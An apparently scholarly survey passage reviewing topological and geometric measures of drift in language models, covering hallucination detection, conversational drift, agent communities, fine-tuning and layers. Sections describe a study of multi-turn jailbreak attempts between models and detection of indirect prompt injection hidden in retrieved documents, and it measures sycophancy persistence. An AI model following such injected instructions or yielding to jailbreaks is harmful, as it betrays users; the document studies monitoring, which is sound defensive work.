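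When no token is relevant to an attention head, the head often puts most of its weight on the first token, which then acts as an attention sink. Bazarova and colleagues found that the heads TOHA selects do this more in hallucinated answers. Yet the first token belongs to the prompt, so an answer token that gives it a weight of 0.95 looks well grounded. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) reinterprets several attention-based detectors, including TOHA, in terms of sinks, and warns that sinks in the prompt are not a reliable sign of grounding. Still, classifiers that used only attention to the first token had AUCs of 0.61 to 0.65, so attention to the sink alone doesn't explain TOHA's results.

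*HalluZig* (2026) extends the approach by using zigzag persistence to follow features of the attention graph from layer to layer, and reports better results than its baselines on most datasets. However, one of these baselines was very weak. At a false-positive rate of 5%, it caught 5% to 14% of hallucinations in summaries, while guessing would catch 5%.

*CodeTD* (2026) reports that its own topological method beats two versions of TOHA at identifying incorrect computer code. This is a harder test for TOHA than for *CodeTD*, because TOHA was designed for answers based on supplied documents.

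A competing, non-topological method describes each attention graph by the eigenvalues of its Laplacian, a matrix built from the graph's links. According to *Detecting Hallucination in LLMs* (2026), this method worked best with 100 eigenvalues per head. For a model with 32 layers of 32 heads, that makes 102,400 numbers per answer, while TOHA takes the average of at most ten.

### Drift over the turns of a conversation

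A conversation can change direction gradually, with no single turn that looks unusual. *Geometry of Divergence* (2026) measures this with the hidden state of the last token of each user message, taken from one middle or later layer. If vₜ is the change in this hidden state from turn t − 1 to turn t, the temporal curvature is

κₜ = (vₜ · vₜ₋₁) / (‖vₜ‖ ‖vₜ₋₁‖).

The measure is 1 if the conversation keeps moving in the same direction, 0 if it turns at a right angle and −1 if it reverses. It is geometric, not topological, and is unrelated to the Ricci curvature in Russell's theory.

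The baseline for κ is about −0.5 if a conversation stays on one subject and its hidden states scatter independently around a fixed centre. Let s² be their average squared distance from that centre. The average of vₜ · vₜ₋₁ is then −s², because the two changes share the state hₜ₋₁ with opposite signs, and each change has an average squared length of 2s². A value near 0 could therefore indicate some movement away from the subject, and a moderately negative value needn't mean that the conversation has turned back.

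In *Old Habits Die Hard* (ICML 2026), Simhi, Barez and colleagues ask whether a model's behaviour on one turn affects its behaviour on the next. They simulated conversations from lists of similar questions and recorded whether each answer contained a hallucination, refused the request or gave in to the user's opinion (sycophancy).

For each behaviour, they add two probabilities: that an answer shows the behaviour if the previous one did, and that it doesn't if the previous one didn't. The sum is 1 if the previous answer makes no difference. For refusal it was 1.57 and 1.59 on two datasets, and for hallucination 1.12 and 1.13. They also average the hidden states of answers with and without the behaviour and measure the angle between the two averages. The angle was 34 to 67 degrees for refusal and 6 to 14 degrees for hallucination.

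Across 18 combinations of model and dataset, the sum and the angle had a rank correlation of 0.78. Simhi and colleagues describe this as a geometric trap, in which a large gap between the two kinds of hidden state keeps the model in its current behaviour. Their measure is an angle and does not use the holes or clusters in a barcode.

The correlation comes mainly from differences between the three behaviours. Each behaviour has two datasets, and when we average over the models, the dataset with the larger angle has the smaller sum for every behaviour. The two sums are nearly equal for refusal and hallucination, but for sycophancy they are 1.14 and 1.33. When the researchers shuffled the questions so that the subject kept changing, the angles stayed about the same, but the sum hardly rose with the angle. A large angle alone is therefore not evidence that the conversation's history is affecting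 the model.

Some of the persistence may also come from similarity between questions. A model that refuses one dangerous request will probably refuse a similar one, even with no memory of the first. To check this, the researchers took one model and compared its answers to the same question after different previous answers. The sums were between 1.03 and 1.20, including 1.17 and 1.05 for refusal. History still has some effect, but it looks much smaller than in the main experiment. Calculating the sums requires only the model's answers, so the researchers could also do this for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, whose hidden states are not public.

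*PsychoPass*, a working paper from the Indian Institute of Management Bangalore, studies conversations in which one model repeatedly tries to get another to give an answer it should withhold. Each message is a point, and geometric features describe the path from message to message, such as its length, speed and directness. The researchers simulated 7,525 conversations of up to eight turns, and the attack succeeded in about 70% of them.

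The classifiers first distinguished successful attempts from failed ones with an AUC of 0.991. But failed attempts ran to the eight-turn limit, while successful ones ended after 3.3 turns on average. Removing the number of turns from the features made no difference, because path length increases with every message and so gave the same information.

The researchers then cut the longer conversations to their first six turns, which left 2,926 conversations. The AUC fell to between 0.65 and 0.70. About 30% of the alarms were correct, compared with 22% for alarms raised at random. With only the first two turns, the AUC was still above chance, while a safety classifier that reads the content did no better than guessing.

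An encoder that uses only word counts detected this signal slightly better than a modern embedding model did, with average AUCs of 0.68 to 0.70 against 0.65 to 0.67, but the difference was within the noise. Circularity, the feature closest to a topological one, uses the messages' distances from their centre to look for paths that return to earlier regions. It wasn't reliably useful in any version of the six-turn test, but six turns give only 12 points, so this result doesn't rule out loops in longer conversations.

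All the conversations in the study were hostile, so the results show how well the features predict which attempts succeed. A monitor would also have to distinguish hostile conversations from ordinary ones that change subject.

### Communities of AI agents

Drift can also build up across many models that read one another's text. On the social platform MoltBook, AI agents write the posts and replies. In *Lexical Persistence Without Semantic Entrenchment in AI Agent Communities*, Lin, Chang and colleagues (2026) compare MoltBook's first eight weeks with two human communities, Reddit and the Taiwanese forum PTT. Each word has one vector per week, or per month for PTT. They measure the average cosine distance between a word's vectors in successive periods, which isn't a topological measure.

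The average drift was 0.2255 on MoltBook, compared with 0.111 on PTT and 0.120 on Reddit. Based on the reported overlaps, a MoltBook word kept roughly 11 of its 25 nearest neighbours from one week to the next, compared with 14 on Reddit. MoltBook drifted more than all eight Reddit forums in the study, including those on similar subjects.

Lin and colleagues conclude that words can spread and remain popular among agents without entrenchment, in which repeated use settles a word's meaning. More than 521 agents used "crustafarian", a word for followers of a religion that agents had invented on the platform. Its nearest neighbours changed from other invented words to general religious vocabulary. This may be because conversations on the platform don't update the agents' weights, so new conventions can't accumulate in them.

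The main evidence for this is autocorrelation, which measures whether a word that moves more than usual in one period tends to do so in the next. The average was 0.622 on PTT and 0.313 on Reddit. On MoltBook it was 0.167, no higher than expected by chance, as estimated by shuffling the order of the weeks.

There are several reasons to be cautious about this explanation. A new Reddit forum had a drift of 0.461 in its first eight weeks, twice that of MoltBook. The researchers discount this because the forum was growing quickly, but MoltBook was also new. MoltBook's drift was unusually high even when they assigned its text to random weeks, so some of the drift reflects variety in the text rather than change over time. On Chirper, another platform for AI agents, the drift was only 0.135.

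The autocorrelations are also unreliable with so few weeks. When the researchers cut Reddit's longer record to MoltBook's length, its average autocorrelation fell to 0.021. They cite the small overlap with MoltBook's range as support for their conclusion, but 0.021 is lower than MoltBook's 0.167, which suggests the opposite. The higher drift on MoltBook is better supported than the claim about entrenchment, but a second method, which compares individual occurrences of the words that drifted most, gave a much smaller gap (0.093 for MoltBook and 0.081 for Reddit).

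*Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (Kopteva, 2026) followed the same platform in April and May 2026 at much shorter intervals. Each observation covers up to 750 posts, grouped by age, and each point is the embedding of a post's title and first 300 characters. Kopteva's measures are also geometric. She compares the average embeddings of different observations and age groups, and repeats the comparisons on shuffled data.

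The averages lost much of their similarity within several hours and showed no strong weekly pattern. Posts three to eight hours old also differed from those 12 to 24 hours old by more than shuffling would produce. This is consistent with the weak weekly autocorrelation in the other study, because agents can change subjects from hour to hour without changing what their words mean.

Several other patterns that looked convincing disappeared under Kopteva's controls, so barcodes of the posts would need the same checks. Each age group would also need the same number of posts, since a smaller group tends to have longer H0 bars.

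## Changes of shape during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller, selected set of texts. It changes the model's weights and therefore its hidden states for any given prompt. Drift is easier to isolate here than in a conversation, because researchers can run the same prompts through the model before, during and after training. Malhotra and colleagues did this with persistent homology and published the results in August 2026 in the proceedings of TAG-DS, a conference on topology, algebra and geometry in data science. They conclude that barcodes reveal changes inside a model that coarse behavioural scores don't show.

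### Four models and twelve runs

Malhotra and colleagues used LoRA to fine-tune TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters), Gemma 3 (1 billion), Phi-3-mini (3.8 billion) and Mistral 7B on replies that human raters had preferred in a public collection of conversations. Phi-3-mini had already learned to follow instructions, while the other three were base models, which had only learned to continue text. Each model had three runs, one on conversations about helpfulness, one on conversations about harmlessness and one on a mixture, for a total of twelve.

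The two smallest models trained for 300 steps, with a checkpoint every 50 steps, and the two larger ones for 400 steps, with a checkpoint every 100. The researchers also saved a checkpoint every five steps up to step 50 to see the beginning in more detail. The 750 prompts were split equally among helpful, harmful and benign. Most of the results concern the final-token hidden states for the harmful prompts at the fourth of the five layers.

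To measure how fast the shape changes, they compute

vₜ = W₂(Dₜ, Dₜ₋₁),

where Dₜ is the H1 barcode at checkpoint t and W₂ is the order-2 Wasserstein distance. They call this the topological velocity. They then add up the velocities in the first third of training and divide by the sum over the whole of it. If the shape changed at a steady rate, this share would be about one third.

### An early burst of change

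In the detailed checkpoints, the velocity rose, peaked and fell again within 50 steps. It peaked at step 15 or 20 in Gemma and at step 5 or 10 in Phi-3 and Mistral. To test whether the change was concentrated early, the researchers repeatedly shuffled the order of the checkpoints and recomputed the early share of the change. The real order had a significantly larger early share in 11 of the 12 runs. The exception was Gemma trained for helpfulness (p = 0.12). When the researchers repeated the early part of training in three of the models with new random seeds, the velocity followed nearly the same curve.

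The burst is therefore reproducible but not very surprising, because most training makes its largest changes first and then slows down. If a quantity covers a tenth of the remaining distance to its final value at each of 30 checkpoints, 68% of its movement falls within the first ten, so it would pass the same test. The average position, the total variance and the mean distance between points also changed most in the early burst, so finding it didn't require topology.

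It is also unclear how much of the training the test covers. Shuffling five checkpoints 100 steps apart gives only 120 orders, so the smallest possible p-value is about 0.008. Mistral's p-values were about 0.001, so its test must have used the detailed checkpoints. The "first third" would then be roughly the first 17 of 50 steps, in a run of 400.

Malhotra and colleagues suggest that the peak comes earlier in larger models. However, their four models come from four different families, and one was trained differently from the start, so size is only one of several possible reasons for the difference in timing.

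*Optimizing Soft Prompt Tuning via Structural Evolution* (2026) describes a similar early peak in training that keeps the model's weights fixed and adjusts only a few artificial vectors placed before the prompt. Averaged over six datasets, the mean length of the H1 bars, which represent loops, rose briefly at the start and quickly returned to its baseline. This peak is in the length of the bars, not in the rate at which the barcode changes.

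### What continued after the simpler measures settled

The best evidence that topology adds information beyond simpler measures comes from the period after the burst. In Gemma's harmlessness run, the movement of the average and the change in variance had fallen to their lowest levels by about step 35, while the H1 velocity stayed higher. Phi-3 showed the same pattern, including for the mean distance between points. Malhotra and colleagues infer that the hidden states were still reorganising in ways the simpler measures did not detect.

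The hidden states may have been moving without reorganising. The three simpler measures are averages, so random movements cancel out. Suppose each of 250 hidden states shifts at random, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in every dimension. Their average then shifts by only about 0.1/√250 = 0.006 in each dimension. Movements don't cancel in the Wasserstein distance, because every change in a bar adds to it. If 200 short loops each shift by 0.01, the order-2 distance is √(200 × 0.01²) = 0.14, the same as if one loop had shifted by 0.14 and the rest hadn't changed. Slight jitter from step to step could therefore keep the H1 velocity up without any lasting change of structure.

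Two checks would help to separate these explanations. The first is to measure the distance between barcodes of two subsamples from the same checkpoint, which shows how high the velocity can be when the model hasn't changed. The second is to measure how far each prompt's hidden state has moved, on average. The prompts are the same throughout, so researchers can match the points directly, as PRISM does at the final layer. Opposite movements don't cancel in this average. If this average stayed high for as long as the H1 velocity did, the barcode would have added no information.

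### Whether the outputs concealed the change

The claim of hidden change depends on the three base models, whose refusal rate stayed at 2 to 3%. Phi-3's refusal rate rose to between 8% and 40%, depending on the training data.

The researchers measured refusals on only 60 prompts, so 2 to 3% means one or two refusals. If training had tripled the true rate from 2% to 6%, they would still have had a 29% chance of seeing two or fewer. They could easily have missed a small change in behaviour.

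The next-token probabilities did change. The researchers measured this behavioural velocity as the Jensen–Shannon divergence between successive checkpoints' probabilities, averaged over a fixed set of prompts, and compared its timing with that of the topological velocity. The table shows the step at which each velocity peaked.

| Model | Helpful: topology, output | Harmless: topology, output | Mixed: topology, output |
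|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 15, 20 | 20, 20 | 20, 20 |
| Phi-3-mini | 10, 15 | 5, 10 | 5, 5 |
| Mistral 7B | 5, 10 | 10, 10 | 5, 10 |

Topology peaked one checkpoint before the other measure in five of the nine runs and at the same checkpoint in the other four. If the runs were independent and neither measure tended to lead, the chance of topology peaking first in all five untied runs would be 1 in 32. But the burst looked nearly the same for all three kinds of training data, so the nine runs are closer to three independent observations than to nine.

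A lead of one checkpoint also doesn't show that the change was invisible in the outputs, because the two measures respond differently to the same movement. Suppose a model can answer only "yes" or "no", and training moves the logit of "yes" relative to "no" from −6 to −2.5 in the first five steps and from −2.5 to 0 in the next five. The hidden state moves further in the first interval. But the probability of "yes" goes from 0.2% to 7.6% and then to 50%, so the Jensen–Shannon divergence is about five times larger in the second. The representation appears to lead by one checkpoint, although the change was visible in the probabilities from the start.

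The coarse score was the only one of the four levels at which drift can show that did not change. The study gives good evidence that refusal rates are a poor way to monitor fine-tuning, but no evidence that a barcode would have revealed anything before the probabilities did.

### Whether different training data leave different shapes

Malhotra and colleagues also claim that the three kinds of training data leave distinguishable traces in the barcodes. They average the 41 barcode numbers at each checkpoint, take the squared distance between each pair of data kinds, and add these distances up over the checkpoints to get a total, U. A large U means the different kinds of data moved the shape along different paths.

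They could test U only for the first 50 steps, which they repeated with three seeds. The differences were far from significant, with p-values of 0.998 for TinyLlama, 0.92 for Gemma and 0.93 for Mistral. They conclude that the early burst is common to all three kinds of data and that the differences emerge mainly by the end of training. But the evidence from the end of training comes from single runs, so those differences might reflect either the data or ordinary variation between runs.

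The p-values are suspiciously high. If the data made no difference and the nine runs of each model were independent, all three p-values would reach 0.92 about once in 2,000 times. This is probably because the researchers used the same three seeds for every kind of data. Each seed sets the starting values of the LoRA matrices and the order of the data. Each real group of three runs contains all three seeds, so their effects cancel when we compare the groups. A shuffled group may contain the same seed twice, which makes the shuffled groups differ more than the real ones.

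Shuffling the labels only within each seed would correct this. It would leave 36 distinct divisions, so the smallest possible p-value would be about 0.03. Until someone does this, the high p-values are weak evidence that the three kinds of data have the same early effect.

In a further analysis, a classifier used the 41 numbers to identify which run a barcode came from. It succeeded by step 50 to 100, even where refusals hadn't changed. This doesn't show that the barcodes reflect what the model learned, because two runs on the same data with different seeds might be just as easy to tell apart.

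The three kinds of training mostly moved the barcode numbers in the same direction, and harmlessness training usually moved them furthest. The median cosine similarity between the changes was 0.79 to 0.94, depending on the model, so much of the change may come from training on dialogue of any kind. Fine-tuning on neutral conversations would show how much.

The H0 persistence entropy fell in the three base models but rose in Phi-3. Malhotra and colleagues attribute the difference to Phi-3's earlier instruction training, but Phi-3 also differs from the others in its architecture and original training data. Fine-tuning the base and instruction-trained versions of one model would be a fairer test.

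### Whether representations or behaviour change first

Over longer training, behaviour can change well before the representations that support it. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on an artificial language whose rules they knew completely. A symbol at the top of a tree expands into two symbols, each of these into two more, and so on down to the visible tokens. Each symbol can expand in several ways, which are synonyms because they stand for the same symbol. In one experiment, each symbol had six possible expansions, and the researchers then fine-tuned the model on text that used only three of them.

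The deleted expansions' share of the model's output soon fell from a half to almost zero. But when the researchers put a deleted expansion into the context in place of one of its synonyms, the hidden state used to predict the next token hardly changed, and the model still predicted well. The hidden states for the synonyms diverged only after orders of magnitude more training, and the predictions got worse at the same time.

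The two changes also depend differently on the learning rate η, which sets the size of each update. If every update pushes a weight in the same direction, n updates move it about ηn, so the number needed to cover a fixed distance is proportional to 1/η. If the directions are random, n updates move it only about η√n, and the number needed is proportional to 1/η². Luo and colleagues found that the number of updates before the behaviour was lost followed 1/η and the number before the representation was lost followed 1/η², so halving the learning rate would double the first number and quadruple the second. They take this as evidence that the training signal removes the behaviour, while accumulated noise slowly degrades the representation.

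They found a similar gap in a model that had learned two languages and was then trained on only one. Like Malhotra and colleagues, they tracked "representations", but with a much narrower measure, which compares the hidden states for two expressions of the same thing. If fine-tuning moved both hidden states in the same way, this measure would stay high, while a barcode might change a lot. The early burst in Malhotra and colleagues' models probably belongs to the fast phase, when the outputs are changing too.

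*Represented but misread* (2026) also suggests that a model's outputs can change while much of the information inside it remains. The paper trained probes, simple classifiers that read a property from hidden states, to detect who had written a text. Probes trained on a base model worked almost as well on the same model after further training. The average loss in sensitivity d′, the gap between two classes in standard deviations, was at most 0.15 at any depth. From the middle layers onwards, the effect of training appeared mostly in the tokens after the text, where the model forms its answer. A barcode built from final tokens could therefore change while the model's representation of the text stayed much the same.

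In one well-studied case, a loop forms in the embeddings just as the model's behaviour changes. Some small models first memorise their training examples and only much later learn the general rule, a delay known as grokking. In *Topological Signatures of Grokking*, Tang, García-Redondo and colleagues (2026) trained models to add numbers modulo a prime, which works like adding hours on a clock. The numbers form a circle, so a loop in the embeddings has a clear interpretation.

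For the prime 197, the longest H1 bar of a transformer's number embeddings stayed near 0.08 while the model memorised, then rose to between 0.20 and 0.25 as it began to answer new sums correctly. The rise happened around steps 15,000 to 20,000 when the model trained on 30% of the possible sums, and around steps 35,000 to 45,000 when it trained on 20%. The bar gave no early warning in either case. The intrinsic dimension of the model's hidden states, a simpler measure, also detected the transition, falling from between 20 and 25 to about 5 at the same time.

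*A Topological Signature of Learning under Noisy Labels* (2026) found that total H1 persistence fell, rather than rose, as the model learned the rule in ten of twelve runs on similar arithmetic. Tang and colleagues measured the rise described above in the embeddings of the numbers, after centring and rescaling their clouds. The 2026 study used raw distances between 300 test inputs. Without rescaling, all of a cloud's bars get shorter if the cloud shrinks, so the two results may not conflict. A rise or fall in H1 persistence can be interpreted only if researchers specify which points they used and how they scaled them.

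### A test that compares whole landscapes

Malhotra and colleagues chose training that people use in practice. Tyler Ashoff and Jordan Rodu, statisticians at the University of Virginia, instead trained a model to lose distinctions between words, then checked whether a topological test could track the change. They derive the test and apply it to images in *Persistent Convolution* (2026), and apply it to language in a follow-up, *Semantic Alignment of AI Models* (August 2026). Both papers are preprints and draw on Ashoff's 2026 doctoral dissertation, also called *Persistent Convolution*.

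The test draws many random subsamples from each of two sets of embeddings and computes a barcode for every subsample. In these experiments it uses only H0 bars, so it compares how the points join into groups and ignores holes. It then converts each barcode into either a landscape, which takes the maximum of the bars' tents, or a silhouette, which takes their weighted average.

In an ordinary landscape, the first landscape function shows only the longest H0 bar. All H0 bars begin at 0, so the tent for a bar that ends at 1 lies entirely beneath the tent for a bar that ends at 2. Ashoff and Rodu solve this by rotating the diagram a further 22.5 degrees before drawing the tents. The shorter bar's tent then runs from 0.38 to 0.92 and the longer bar's from 0.77 to 1.85, so both are visible.

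If A and B are the two collections of landscapes, with n in each, the energy statistic is

T = (n/2) × (2·D(A, B) − D(A, A) − D(B, B)),

where D is the average distance between a landscape from the first collection and one from the second. T is zero when the collections are identical and grows as they separate. The p-value comes from shuffling the landscapes between the two collections.

The landscapes come from overlapping subsamples, so the test exaggerates significance. If the average distance is 1.00 within each collection and 1.02 between them, T rises from 2 with 100 subsamples to 20 with 1,000, even though no texts have been added. A steady trend in T across a series of models is more informative than the p-values. Ashoff and Rodu do not establish how much T would vary with new data.

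### Words that all mean a visit to an aquarium

For its main language experiment, "Detecting Semantic Drift in Language Models from the Topology of Their Embeddings" collected 284 example uses of words related to "break", "cut", "run" and "play" from WordNet. Each point was the embedding of the word in its sentence. The paper then fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on text that gave every word the same definition, "to go to an aquarium". If the training worked, the words would lose their separate meanings, a change the paper calls concept collapse.

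Ashoff and Rodu trained versions of the model at seven LoRA strengths, a setting that multiplies the effect of the added matrices. The strengths ranged from 0.125 to 8, where 1 is the usual baseline. As the strength increased, the landscapes moved further from those of the original model. The energy statistic was significant even for some of the weaker adaptations, while a Wasserstein distance and a Jensen–Shannon distance were significant only for the stronger ones. The paper plots the scores against strength but doesn't list their values.

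The landscapes also moved towards those of an artificial cloud in which every point is equally far from every other. Ashoff and Rodu take this as the signature of collapse. But in their work on images, the same cloud means nearly the opposite: a model that treats each picture as its own category. Since they normalise the embeddings, the test can't easily distinguish words that have all become alike from words that have all become equally different. Plain noise would also look similar, because of distance concentration.

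*Semantic Alignment of AI Models* reports no measure of the model's output, so we can't tell whether this drift was hidden. A model that has repeatedly read that "break" means "to go to an aquarium" may well say so when asked. Asking each version to define the words, or reading the probability it gives to the aquarium definition, would have shown at what strength the change became visible. If the landscapes had changed at a strength where these probabilities hadn't, that would have been evidence of hidden drift.

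The paper also lacks a simpler baseline. The Wasserstein and Jensen–Shannon distances use the same landscapes and silhouettes, so they compare ways of scoring a topological summary and don't show whether topology was necessary. The obvious alternative is to measure how much closer two uses of the same word are than uses of different words, which would test the loss of distinctions directly. CKA between the original and adapted models would be another check that takes little compute.

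### Image models with near-perfect scores

Ashoff and Rodu did measure behaviour in their image experiments. They fine-tuned CLIP, a model that represents images and text in the same space, to recognise paintings by Turner, Serebriakova and Chagall. Across the same seven strengths, accuracy stayed between 96.9% and 100%, while the landscapes moved steadily towards those of three separate groups. The accuracies are consistent with a test set of 64 paintings, on which the least accurate version made two mistakes.

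This resembles the flat refusal rate in the base models. The score had almost no room to rise, and it ignores how confident the model is. Stronger fine-tuning that separates the artists more cleanly would probably also raise the probability the model gives to the correct artist, and the researchers could have measured that.

The version with a strength of 0.5 did not follow the trend. Ashoff and Rodu trained four more versions with strengths near it and found that several of them also had a different structure. They suggest that training in this range leads to a different but equally accurate solution. But they did only one run per strength, so they can't say how much the structure varies between runs at the same strength.

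A second image experiment used 312 drawings that change gradually from a point into a line, a triangle and so on up to a circle, and then back to a point. Five small networks learned to name the nearest basic shape. One was trained only on drawings close to the basic shapes, another on all the drawings, and the other three on sets in between. All five scored at least 96.8%, but the embeddings of the first network formed a smooth ring, while those of the network trained on all the drawings formed tighter clusters.

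The networks' scores match partly because each network was tested only on drawings from the same restricted range as its training drawings, while the embeddings covered all 312 drawings. The network that had seen only clear shapes never had to name an ambiguous one. An ordinary accuracy score might have revealed the difference if every network had been tested on the full range.

### Checkpoints and translations

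The same test can track a model's original training. Ashoff and Rodu applied it to 358 word uses in 30 checkpoints of OLMo 2 1B, whose developers publish its intermediate versions. Half the checkpoints came from the long first stage of training, in which the landscapes gradually moved away from those of the untrained model but varied considerably from one checkpoint to the next. The rest came from a second stage, which the developers ran three times, each time lowering the learning rate to zero. The landscapes differed most while the learning rate was high and converged as it fell. Any measure of drift should settle this way, since a model with a learning rate of zero doesn't change.

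They also compared the layers of the finished model. The landscapes changed sharply in the early layers and smoothly in the later ones, and their distance from the equidistant cloud grew with depth. This might mean that later layers group word uses more clearly, although the test doesn't show whether the groups match the words' meanings.

Finally, they compared languages. Eight models each embedded 200 pairs of translated texts for English and French, English and German, and English and Hindi, and the test compared the two languages' clouds. The clouds were generally more similar for models designed to produce embeddings than for models designed to generate translations. BGE-M3 did well overall. Qwen3-Embedding did particularly well on German but fell behind some generative models on French and Hindi.

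Translations should preserve meaning, so we would expect a good model to produce similar clouds. But the test uses ordinary barcodes, which ignore which point is which, as Ashoff and Rodu acknowledge in their paper on images. A model could give every French sentence the position of the wrong English one and still get a perfect score of zero. Counting how often a sentence's nearest neighbour in the other language is its own translation would catch this without barcodes.

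## Changes of shape across layers and under manipulated inputs

Zigzag persistence follows each cluster or loop from one layer of a model to the next, which separate barcodes for each layer can't do. Other researchers compare the shape of a model's hidden states at the same layer for ordinary and manipulated inputs.

### Following a loop through the layers

*Persistent Topological Features in Large Language Models* (Gardinazzi, Viswanathan and colleagues, ICML 2025) applies zigzag persistence to language models. Each point is the hidden state of a prompt's last token. At each layer, the method links every prompt to its k nearest neighbours and fills in a triangle wherever three prompts are all linked to one another. This gives one complex per layer, and the layer number replaces the distance scale.

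Unlike the complexes at successive scales, those at successive layers don't contain one another, because two prompts may be neighbours at layer 10 but not at layer 11. Between each pair of layers, the researchers therefore insert the intersection, which contains only the links and triangles that both layers share:

K₁ ⊇ K₁ ∩ K₂ ⊆ K₂ ⊇ K₂ ∩ K₃ ⊆ K₃ …

Here K₁ is the complex at layer 1, and so on. A hole survives from one layer to the next if a loop in the intersection goes around it in both layers. The name "zigzag" comes from the alternating direction of the inclusions.

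The square of words from earlier shows the advantage of zigzag persistence over separate barcodes. With k = 2, the links AB, BC, CD and DA form one loop. If the next layer swaps A and B, the links become AB, AC, CD and DB, which also form one loop, so separate barcodes would be identical. But the intersection of the two layers' links contains only AB and CD, which form no loop, so zigzag persistence records that the first loop ends and a new one begins. Neighbour overlap would also detect this swap, with less computation.

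Nearest-neighbour links also don't depend on the overall scale of distances. If a layer doubled every distance, the bars of an ordinary barcode would change, but each prompt would keep its nearest neighbours, so every feature would remain.

Gardinazzi and colleagues summarise the result with two main quantities. The relative frequency of births measures how often new features appear at each layer, and inter-layer persistence measures how long features survive. The simplest way to express survival is as a share:

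S(ℓ, ℓ′) = (features at layer ℓ that survive to layer ℓ′) / (features at layer ℓ).

Suppose layer 10 has 40 loops. If 30 survive to layer 11, the similarity between those layers is 0.75, and if 12 survive to layer 20, the similarity between layers 10 and 20 is 0.30. Many births and low survival mean that the model is rearranging the prompts, while few births and high survival mean that the prompts' neighbourhoods are stable. Gardinazzi and colleagues use births and survival to divide a prompt's passage through the layers into four phases. The workshop paper *Zigzag Persistence of Large Language Models Representations* (Gardinazzi, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) applies the same two quantities to film reviews in three newer open-weight models, Llama 3.1, OSS-20B and Phi-4.

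Low survival can also come from small, unimportant changes. Suppose a loop has 20 links and each link has a 97% chance of lasting to the next layer. If the losses are independent and no other links can close the gap, the loop has a 54% chance of surviving. A survival rate near one half could therefore occur even when nearly all the prompts keep their neighbours.

The researchers tested the measure's practical value through layer pruning, which removes whole layers from a trained model to make it smaller and faster. If most features persist through a stretch of layers, those layers change little and may be redundant. Pruning on this basis worked about as well as the best existing methods. This supports the claim that the measure identifies redundant layers, but doesn't show that topology identifies them better than other measures do.

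### When a change between layers counts as drift

Each layer is meant to transform its input, so the prompts' neighbours should change from layer to layer. Low survival between layers 5 and 15 is therefore not evidence of drift by itself.

The share of loops that survive from one layer to a later one becomes evidence of drift when we compare it with a reference. For example, suppose 80% of the loops at layer 15 survive to layer 20 in a base model, but only 50% do after fine-tuning, with the same prompts and the same k. The difference could reflect a change in how the model processes the prompts. We would still need to know how much the share varies between samples of prompts and between training runs.

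Comparisons must use matching prompts because the descriptors differ between datasets as well as between models. A company that compared last month's film reviews with this month's legal questions might find a new pattern in the births and survival of topological features even if the model had not changed.

Gardinazzi and colleagues also tested shuffled prompts, which contain the same words in a different order. This helps separate the effect of word order from that of vocabulary. But shuffling also destroys grammar, so a change of shape could reflect the model's response to nonsense rather than to a different meaning. Reordering "The dog bit the man" as "The man bit the dog" would be a stricter test, because both sentences are grammatical.

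### Fewer and larger loops

Fay and colleagues compare clean inputs with ones manipulated by indirect prompt injection, in which someone hides an instruction in a document, hoping that a model will follow it instead of the user's request. Their test set of more than 62,000 examples combines users' requests with retrieved documents, some clean and some containing an added task. They study six models trained to follow instructions: Phi-3-mini (3.8 billion parameters), Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B, Mixtral 8×7B, Phi-3-medium (14 billion) and Llama 3 70B.

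At five layers of each model, they computed barcodes from many subsamples of final-token hidden states and reduced each barcode to the 41 numbers described earlier. Compared with clean inputs, manipulated ones typically had:

- H0 bars that ended later, so the points were further apart;
- fewer loops;
- loops that formed at larger scales and lasted longer.

Fay and colleagues call this pattern topological compression, because a few large features replace many small ones. The name is a little misleading, since the cloud itself spreads out.

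Simple enlargement can't explain the whole pattern, because it wouldn't change the number of loops or the persistence entropy. In Mistral's last layer, manipulated inputs gave about 166 fewer loops on average and lower entropy. A change in covariance might explain both differences, because a random cloud that varies in fewer directions can have fewer loops by chance. Comparing each set of hidden states with a Gaussian cloud of the same covariance would test this.

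The pattern has exceptions. In Phi-3-mini's last layer, manipulated inputs produced about 136 more loops rather than fewer. In Mixtral, the difference in loop length reversed in the last layer, and in Llama 3 70B the number of loops showed no consistent direction. Of the three changes, only the increase in the H0 bars had no listed exception.

The average length of the finite H0 bars was also the most important feature at all five layers in the researchers' analysis of Mistral. A program could calculate this average from the minimum spanning tree alone. Fay and colleagues caution that this doesn't mean loops are unimportant, because the H0 and H1 statistics are strongly correlated. The same correlation suggests that the simpler H0 statistics may be enough on their own.

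Manipulated inputs also differ from clean ones because each contains an extra task. These tasks come from several safety and security benchmarks, so the manipulated inputs may vary more in content. That variety could spread out the hidden states even if the model did not follow the added instructions. A fairer comparison would add harmless tasks of similar length and variety to the clean documents.

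### What the perfect classification means

Fay and colleagues trained a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, to distinguish barcodes of clean inputs from those of manipulated inputs. It classified every test case correctly in all six models and at every layer they examined. But each test case was a subsample of up to 4,096 hidden states from one class, not a single prompt.

A large group of inputs is much easier to classify than a single input. Suppose manipulation raises the average of some quantity by a tenth of its standard deviation. If we classify single inputs by which average they are closer to, we will be right about 52% of the time. The average of 4,096 independent inputs has a standard deviation 64 times smaller, so if we classify groups by their averages in the same way, we will be right about 99.9% of the time. Near-perfect accuracy on groups therefore doesn't require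 barcodes or a large effect.

The paper's linear baselines had the harder task of classifying single hidden states. The researchers trained them on 70% of a set of 1,000 clean and 1,000 manipulated examples from Mistral and tested them on the rest.

| Layer | Linear discriminant, single inputs | Logistic regression, single inputs | Barcodes, groups of inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.995 | 0.870 | 1.000 |
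| 8 | 1.000 | 0.995 | 1.000 |
| 16 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 24 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 32 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

An accuracy of 0.995 on 600 test examples means three mistakes. Fay and colleagues conclude that barcodes generally outperform the linear methods, especially in early layers, but in this comparison barcodes use thousands of inputs per decision and the linear methods use only one.

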